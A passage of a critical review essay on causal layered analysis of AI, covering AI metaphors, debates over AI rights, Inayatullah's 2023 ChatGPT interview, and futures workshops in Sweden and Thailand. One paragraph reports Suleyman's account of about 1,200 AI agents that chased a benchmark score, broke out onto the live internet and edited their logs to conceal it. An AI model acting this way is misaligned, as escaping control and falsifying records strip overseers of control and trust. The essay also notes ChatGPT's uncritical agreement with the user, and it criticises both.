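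The second premise is only partly right. A "bureaucratic assistant" does sound harmless, and "assistant" can hide the interests of the company behind it. But the "surveillance monster" is a critic's image, and someone who thinks of AI that way is more likely to demand limits on it than to accept domination.

People also hold several metaphors at once. In *Fear and Awe*, Vallis, Wilson and Casey (2025) collected metaphors for generative AI from 15 support staff, 3 students and 10 academics at an Australian business school. Participants wrote them on sticky notes and marked one another's with ticks, crosses and question marks. Metaphors of function, such as a Swiss army knife, got the most ticks. Vallis and colleagues argue that calling AI a tool plays down its built-in values and biases, a view close to Milojević and Inayatullah's. But participants also described AI as an invader, a "frenemy",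 a drunk reviewer and a slave "if you can control it". With 28 people and no comparison group, the exercise is a good record of the variety of images but can't show what effects any of them has.

The third premise has the weakest support. The crime experiments measured opinions just after people had read a paragraph, and Khadpe's team measured attitudes to one agent. Neither tracked changes in a worldview or an economic system over years. The history of rights gives the premise some support, because campaigners did change how the public pictured slaves and women. But they also organised, went to court and sometimes fought, so it is hard to tell how much the new picture contributed. Inayatullah himself writes in his 1998 article that rights will not expand through "polite conferences" and will require cultural, social and political struggle. A new metaphor may help such a struggle, but that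 is a weaker claim than saying it transforms the system.

There is a more modest case for choosing metaphors deliberately. In *Artificial Intelligence and other Speculative Metaphors*, Blythe, Lindley and Murray-Rust (2025) used a custom GPT to generate many variants on the phrase "artificial intelligence". They propose inventing such phrases as a way to think critically about how people and AI interact. The benefit comes from comparing many images, each of which brings out something the others miss, and does not depend on believing that the right one will change society. Comparing the mirror, the partner and the mycelium in this way is more useful than asking people to adopt all three.

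### Could anything be owed to AI?

The partner image leads back to the question of 1988. Over nearly forty years, Inayatullah has given his own reasons for being open to AI sentience and legal personhood: rights are conventions that societies have repeatedly extended, mind may enter technology, and courts should prepare before a crisis. The joint article adds, more cautiously, that treating AI as disposable carries ethical weight even if AI is not yet alive.

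Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division and whose ideas for international regulation Slaughter discussed, wants people to stop thinking this way. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) calls AI systems "internally hollow" and says they do not feel or suffer. He mainly criticizes Anthropic, which trains its Claude models on a constitution that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain. Suleyman argues that when Claude expresses uncertainty about its status, it is repeating its training and provides no evidence of an inner life. He adds that Claude naturally seems to have a self because Anthropic encourages it to imitate human traits. He also thinks consciousness is very likely biological, because it probably evolved to help organisms stay alive, and a language model has no body to keep stable.

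Suleyman's strongest point is the one about circular evidence, and it applies in both directions. If a company trained its model to deny having feelings, the denials would be equally worthless as evidence. His biological argument is more speculative. He concedes that the science of consciousness is unsettled, which is hard to reconcile with his flat statement that AIs are not conscious. He sounded more flexible in November 2026. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*, reports that he would consider rights for AI if he saw evidence of consciousness.

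Suleyman also argues from consequences. In the Jamaica Gleaner (2025), he warned that AI rights would add a new division to societies already polarised over identity. In 2026 he puts more weight on control. He describes an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents, told to maximise their score on a benchmark, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, broke out onto the live internet and edited their logs to hide what they had done. He asks readers to imagine such agents also believing that humans were violating their rights. The worry is serious, but by his own account the agents did all this for a test score. The incident shows that control is already difficult, but it remains a conjecture that a belief in rights would make control harder.

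Even if Suleyman is right about consciousness, that does not defeat the 1988 argument, because companies have legal personhood and nobody supposes that they feel pain. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) consider human and corporate personhood separately. They argue that human personhood requires consciousness, that current neural networks are unlikely to have it, and that even if they did, it would be the wrong sort, a problem they think gets worse as AI systems come to work in swarms. They argue against corporate personhood for AI by warning of machine-run corporations and loss of control of AI.

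Critics who share much of Inayatullah's politics also object. Birhane (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, warns that talk of robot rights could shield today's AI from legal accountability while it contributes to surveillance and injustice. McNally and Inayatullah had anticipated this tactic in their example of a manufacturer who blames the robot, but they offered no safeguard against it. Stone's conditions illustrate the gap, since an AI system unable to instruct a lawyer would need a guardian, most likely the company that built it. That company could then claim rights in the system's name and name the system as the defendant when something went wrong.

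## The method in use: a ChatGPT interview and workshops

Inayatullah tried CLA on an AI system in January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A LinkedIn contact, Shiqin Choo, had asked the chatbot what CLA was and posted the answer, which got the method's founders, structure and purpose wrong. Commenters suggested giving the chatbot time. In *Interview by Sohail Inayatullah with ChatGPT*, Inayatullah writes that he waited a week and then questioned it himself.

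He began by asking ChatGPT about metaphors, and it compared itself to a "brain" for a computer and to a librarian. When he asked about twenty years ahead, it offered a more sophisticated brain or librarian. It correctly named Inayatullah as the inventor of CLA but gave the layers as literal, mythic, systemic and visionary, and then analysed itself under those headings. He gave it the correct four layers and asked it to try again.

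The second analysis looks better than it is, because ChatGPT kept three of the four paragraphs from its first analysis almost word for word and rearranged them. The litany was still that ChatGPT is a language model that processes text, and the systemic causes were still the technology industry, research, data, computing power and regulation. The old "mythic" paragraph, about people who see ChatGPT as a tool and may overestimate its understanding, became the myth/metaphor layer. The only new sentence was in the worldview layer, where ChatGPT wrote that beliefs about AI's role in society, jobs, privacy and security shape how people understand it. This lists topics but doesn't include what people believe about them.

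Inayatullah called the new version "much better" but said the fourth level needed a metaphor. He suggested a living library, or a "global brain", which he credited to H. G. Wells. Wells's 1938 book was called *World Brain*, but ChatGPT accepted the attribution. Inayatullah then decided "global brain" was too individualistic for something that combined AI with the knowledge of many people. He proposed "Gaian Brains", after Gaia, the idea of the Earth as one living system, and finally asked whether "Gaian Mind" was better.

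ChatGPT called all three suggestions interesting. It approved of the peer-to-peer idea behind "Gaian Brains" because the knowledge comes from many people rather than a central authority. In its next reply, it approved of "Gaian Mind" because a mind implies a central place where decisions happen. Inayatullah thanked it and moved on, although the two reasons contradict each other.

Inayatullah was "amazed" that ChatGPT could do a reasonable CLA of itself, and he praised its designers for its politeness and its frankness about its limits. He had first seen it as a child repeating information, then as a teenager trying to think about its own thinking, and finally as a young adult. He may have settled on the last description simply because ChatGPT chose it when he asked whether it was a child, a teenager or a young adult. He also found it "narcissistic" and "unable to question me", and expected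 bots capable of real dialogue to come next.

In the second part, Inayatullah asked for change progression scenarios and again had to supply the four types himself. ChatGPT's four scenarios differ mainly in how capable ChatGPT becomes. It stays the same, gets more data, talks more like a human, or turns into artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or far exceeds people across most intellectual work. The first two scenarios end with the same unsolved problems, and the last two end with the same sentence on regulation. No owner appears in any of the scenarios. A company could build a superintelligence without changing any of the institutions around it, which would not be radical change in Inayatullah's sense.

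He also asked whether it could imagine having legal rights. ChatGPT answered that rights typically go to living beings who can experience harm or benefit, which overlooks the legal rights that companies have. When he asked it to suppose that a lawyer had argued for its rights, it said the question was for lawmakers and the courts.

### Ownership and outsourced labour

At the end, Inayatullah admits that he did not ask who owned ChatGPT, where it was produced or what part outsourcing played, because he was concentrating on futures studies. He cites Billy Perrigo's 2023 report in *Time* that OpenAI used Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic.

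This is a serious gap in a CLA, since ownership, money and labour belong to the systemic layer. ChatGPT's entry for that layer mentioned data and a "technology industry", but it named no company and left out the people who wrote or filtered the data. An analyst who accepts the entry can't ask which worldview makes cheap outsourced labour look normal, because the entry doesn't mention that labour. The omission most damages the metaphor, "Gaian Mind", which flatters one company by presenting its product as the shared intelligence of the planet. It also affects Inayatullah's praise for the designers, because the Kenyan workers probably helped produce the politeness he admired.

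### Prompts and corrections

Inayatullah supplied the layers, the Gaian metaphors and the three ages, and ChatGPT mostly agreed with him. The pattern is even clearer in a companion piece, *Investigating the Futures Triangle with ChatGPT* (Inayatullah and Mercer, 2023), which presents a conversation about the futures triangle. The triangle's pull is an image of the future that people want, its push is present trends and drivers, and its weight is whatever holds change back. Users then decide whether to clarify the image, take advantage of the trends or work on the barriers.

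ChatGPT described the method inaccurately. After Inayatullah listed the three forces, it replied that it was "now aware" of the triangle, but gave technological advances and global trends as the pull, when they are pushes. It made the same mistake later, so he gave it three correct examples of a pull: a smart hospital, a holistic business and national energy independence. ChatGPT expanded each into a paragraph. "You learn quickly," he told it a little later. Near the end, it listed the layers of CLA as surface, mythic, structural and visionary, nearly the same wrong list as in the interview. It could use corrections while they remained in the conversation, but they did not change the model.

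The transcripts are a good record of how an early chatbot responded to one expert's prompts. They are poor evidence of how AI "sees itself", the question that interested Inayatullah, because he tried no unwelcome suggestions. He could have proposed "parrot" or "cash register" to see whether ChatGPT would call those interesting too. ChatGPT's mistakes in them are also too old to be a guide to the models of 2026.

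*Co-Creating the Future with AI*, by Persson, Amann and colleagues, describes a more careful trial of AI in foresight, though it used scenarios instead of CLA. Ten managers of a municipal energy and environmental company in Borås, Sweden, worked in two groups to choose among opposing trends in recycling, such as abundant or uncertain energy. A facilitator turned each group's choices into prompts, and ChatGPT drafted a scenario while the managers listened to a presentation. One draft presented a trend as good news when some managers considered it bad, and this started a discussion. In CLA terms, the draft revealed a difference in worldview that the managers could not see in the list of trends.

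Six of the ten managers answered a survey in the following weeks. They tended to agree that they felt some ownership of the scenarios and that ChatGPT had added value. On average they rated their memory of their own scenarios at 3.8 and of the others at 3.4. Persson and colleagues had no group that worked without AI, so the benefit may have come from choosing the trends and spending a day on them. They describe the study as something like a pilot, and they used ChatGPT 3.5, already an old model, for the sample scenarios. They advise treating AI as a co-pilot. Inayatullah came to a similar conclusion in 2023, when he wanted AI to do the "grunt" research so that futurists could spend their time with communities.

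### The Thai workshop of November 2023

On 7 and 8 November 2023, over sixty people from Thai government, universities, business and civil society took part in a futures workshop. Milojević, Inayatullah and Ora-orn Poocharoen led it and published a report in July 2024. Poocharoen directs Chiang Mai University's School of Public Policy, which organised the workshop with Thailand's National Intelligence Agency. The organisers recruited people new to futures studies by the snowball method, in which contacts bring in further contacts.

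The facilitators list three aims: to spread futures literacy (skill in thinking about alternative futures), to build a coalition of policy people who would support such work, and to prepare Thailand to host the tenth conference of the Asia-Pacific Futures Network. Testing the method was not among them. The report is a record for the participants, and the facilitators write that it should show them that their work "was heard and valued".

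The six groups worked on water insecurity, nature-based business, AI in the civil service, AI and society, a constitution for 2033 and spirituality in 2033. Scenarios and CLA were the main methods over the two days, but the report covers only the triangle, which the facilitators consider the easiest method for beginners to start with. Each group presented its triangle as a skit. Around the last afternoon, all the groups met to write a national vision for 2045.

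| Group | Pull | Push | Weight | In the vision for 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and society | AI as a legal person | Unethical uses, cheaper and wider AI, a global movement to regulate it | Law that follows precedent, little knowledge of AI among lawyers, a human-centred worldview | Absent |
| Civil service and AI | "Smart" hybrid automated civil servants, open government, privacy | Public expectations, AI in all services, new legal requirements | Shortage of money and talent, fear of change, reliance on certain platforms, an ageing population | A highly automated civil service |
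| Constitution 2033 | An AI-generated constitution, quick to amend, with broad participation | Politically engaged citizens, the internet, AI in government | Resistance from elites, cost, low digital literacy, misconceptions that AI causes | A people-led constitution, with no mention of AI |

In the AI and society group, the pushes do not lead to the pull. Unethical uses of AI and a movement to regulate it are reasons to put rules on the companies that make it, but making AI a legal person needs a further argument. The triangle also has no place for the view that the vision is a mistake, so a human-centred worldview becomes a weight, whatever the reasons for holding it. It is hard to know whose idea the vision was, since Inayatullah had been writing about robot rights since 1988 and the participants asked generative AI for ideas during the session. The full meeting left the idea out of the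 2045 vision. Milojević and colleagues do not explain why, but perhaps the other groups were not persuaded.

The civil service group had the opposite experience. The facilitators thought its weights made change "difficult, if not impossible", yet the national vision included a highly automated civil service. The constitution group stayed optimistic despite a long list of barriers. Thailand went through twenty constitutions and charters between 1932 and 2017, so it probably doesn't need one that is quicker to amend. Drafting software would also do little about resistance from elites, one of the barriers the group listed.

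Milojević and colleagues report no follow-up with participants, no comparison group and no policy change resulting from the workshop. The tenth network conference was scheduled in Bangkok, but the workshop was held partly to prepare for it, so the conference can hardly count as an effect. They concede that the whole vision is probably too hard to achieve and expect more from ideas with cultural and commercial support, such as making Thailand a spiritual destination. A short survey a year later, asking the sixty participants whether they had used any of the methods at work, would have taken little effort and provided some evidence about the first two aims.

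### The AI Buddha and the digital twins

In the 2024 report, the facilitators promised a longer article on the other methods. That article is presumably "Drama to Dharma and the Holographic Buddha", by the same three facilitators and Nok Boonmavichit. Metafuture lists it under Inayatullah's name as in press for 2026, but its *Articles by Ivana Milojević* dates it to 2025.

Milojević and Inayatullah describe the Buddha of the title, or one very like it, in their 2026 article. Participants in a Thai workshop imagined a personal AI Buddha, a hologram that would offer mindfulness, moral guidance and "spiritual alignment". They saw it as part of a spiritual infrastructure for the whole society and an extension of compassion instead of capitalism. The idea resembles that of the 2023 spirituality group, which wanted AI to give people feedback on their spiritual experiences.

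Milojević and colleagues were not surprised by that group's enthusiasm. They cite Susantha Goonatilake's argument that Buddhism and other Indic traditions can accept AI-assisted spirituality more easily than Western ones because they treat the self as fluid. This may be right, but a workshop held only in Thailand cannot show a difference from the West. Inayatullah, the facilitator, may also have influenced the group, since he had published an article with a "Wise E-Buddha" in its title in 2020. As in the ChatGPT interview, the systemic layer lacks detail. Somebody would have to own the infrastructure and decide which Buddhist teachings go into it, which is delicate in a country where the law regulates the monastic order.

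Milojević and Inayatullah suggest using "digital twins", chatbots that answer from a person's texts, for personal and policy advice. They report that Inayatullah and the coder Karla Congson built twins of the Buddha and P. R. Sarkar a year after the workshop. Metafuture's *AI Platform* offers twins of Sarkar and Inayatullah that draw on published works and videos. Inayatullah's twin answers a limited number of prompts for free, and subscribers get a larger set of twins and agents. Metafuture warns that AI can make mistakes and promises not to train the twin on users' conversations.

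A twin that draws on Inayatullah's books should get the four layers right, which would solve the problem from January 2023. It is less likely to become the bot he hoped for then, one that could question him, because it has only his own work to draw on. The Sarkar twin's advice needs more caution because Sarkar died in 1990, so anything it produces about current AI policy is an extrapolation. The subscription is also quite different from the cooperatively owned platforms that Milojević and Inayatullah recommend.

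### Five thousand years of AI

All this material comes from conversations and group sessions, whereas *To Augment Human Capacity* (Farrow, 2019) applies CLA to the historical record. It covers 5,000 years of AI, which requires a very broad definition of the term, since electronic computers date from the 1940s. Farrow combined the four layers with Foucault's genealogy and his idea of discontinuity, the breaks where one way of thinking replaces another.

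Farrow connects the origins of AI to a human drive to expand mental and physical capacity, gain advantage, survive and flourish. She argues that present-day unrest has shifted the worldviews beneath AI, along with the headlines, systemic responses and researchers' priorities. By unrest she means ageing populations, war and displacement, protectionism, and worries about ecology and energy.

Farrow and the 2026 table differ on where the trouble starts. Milojević and Inayatullah blame late-stage capitalism and male-dominated institutions, while Farrow traces it to a drive for advantage that is thousands of years old and would probably survive the end of capitalism. They also differ on the order of events. Farrow thinks upheavals in the world change people's worldviews, whereas Milojević and Inayatullah hope that new metaphors and greater awareness will change the world. Both could be true at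 different times. History is better material for this question than a workshop, because the changes really happened and a historian can date them. If new ways of thinking about machines usually followed wars and shortages, that would support Farrow's order. But anyone who picks the turning points with the four layers already in mind can easily make them fit, so a fair test would need a list of events that somebody else had drawn up beforehand.
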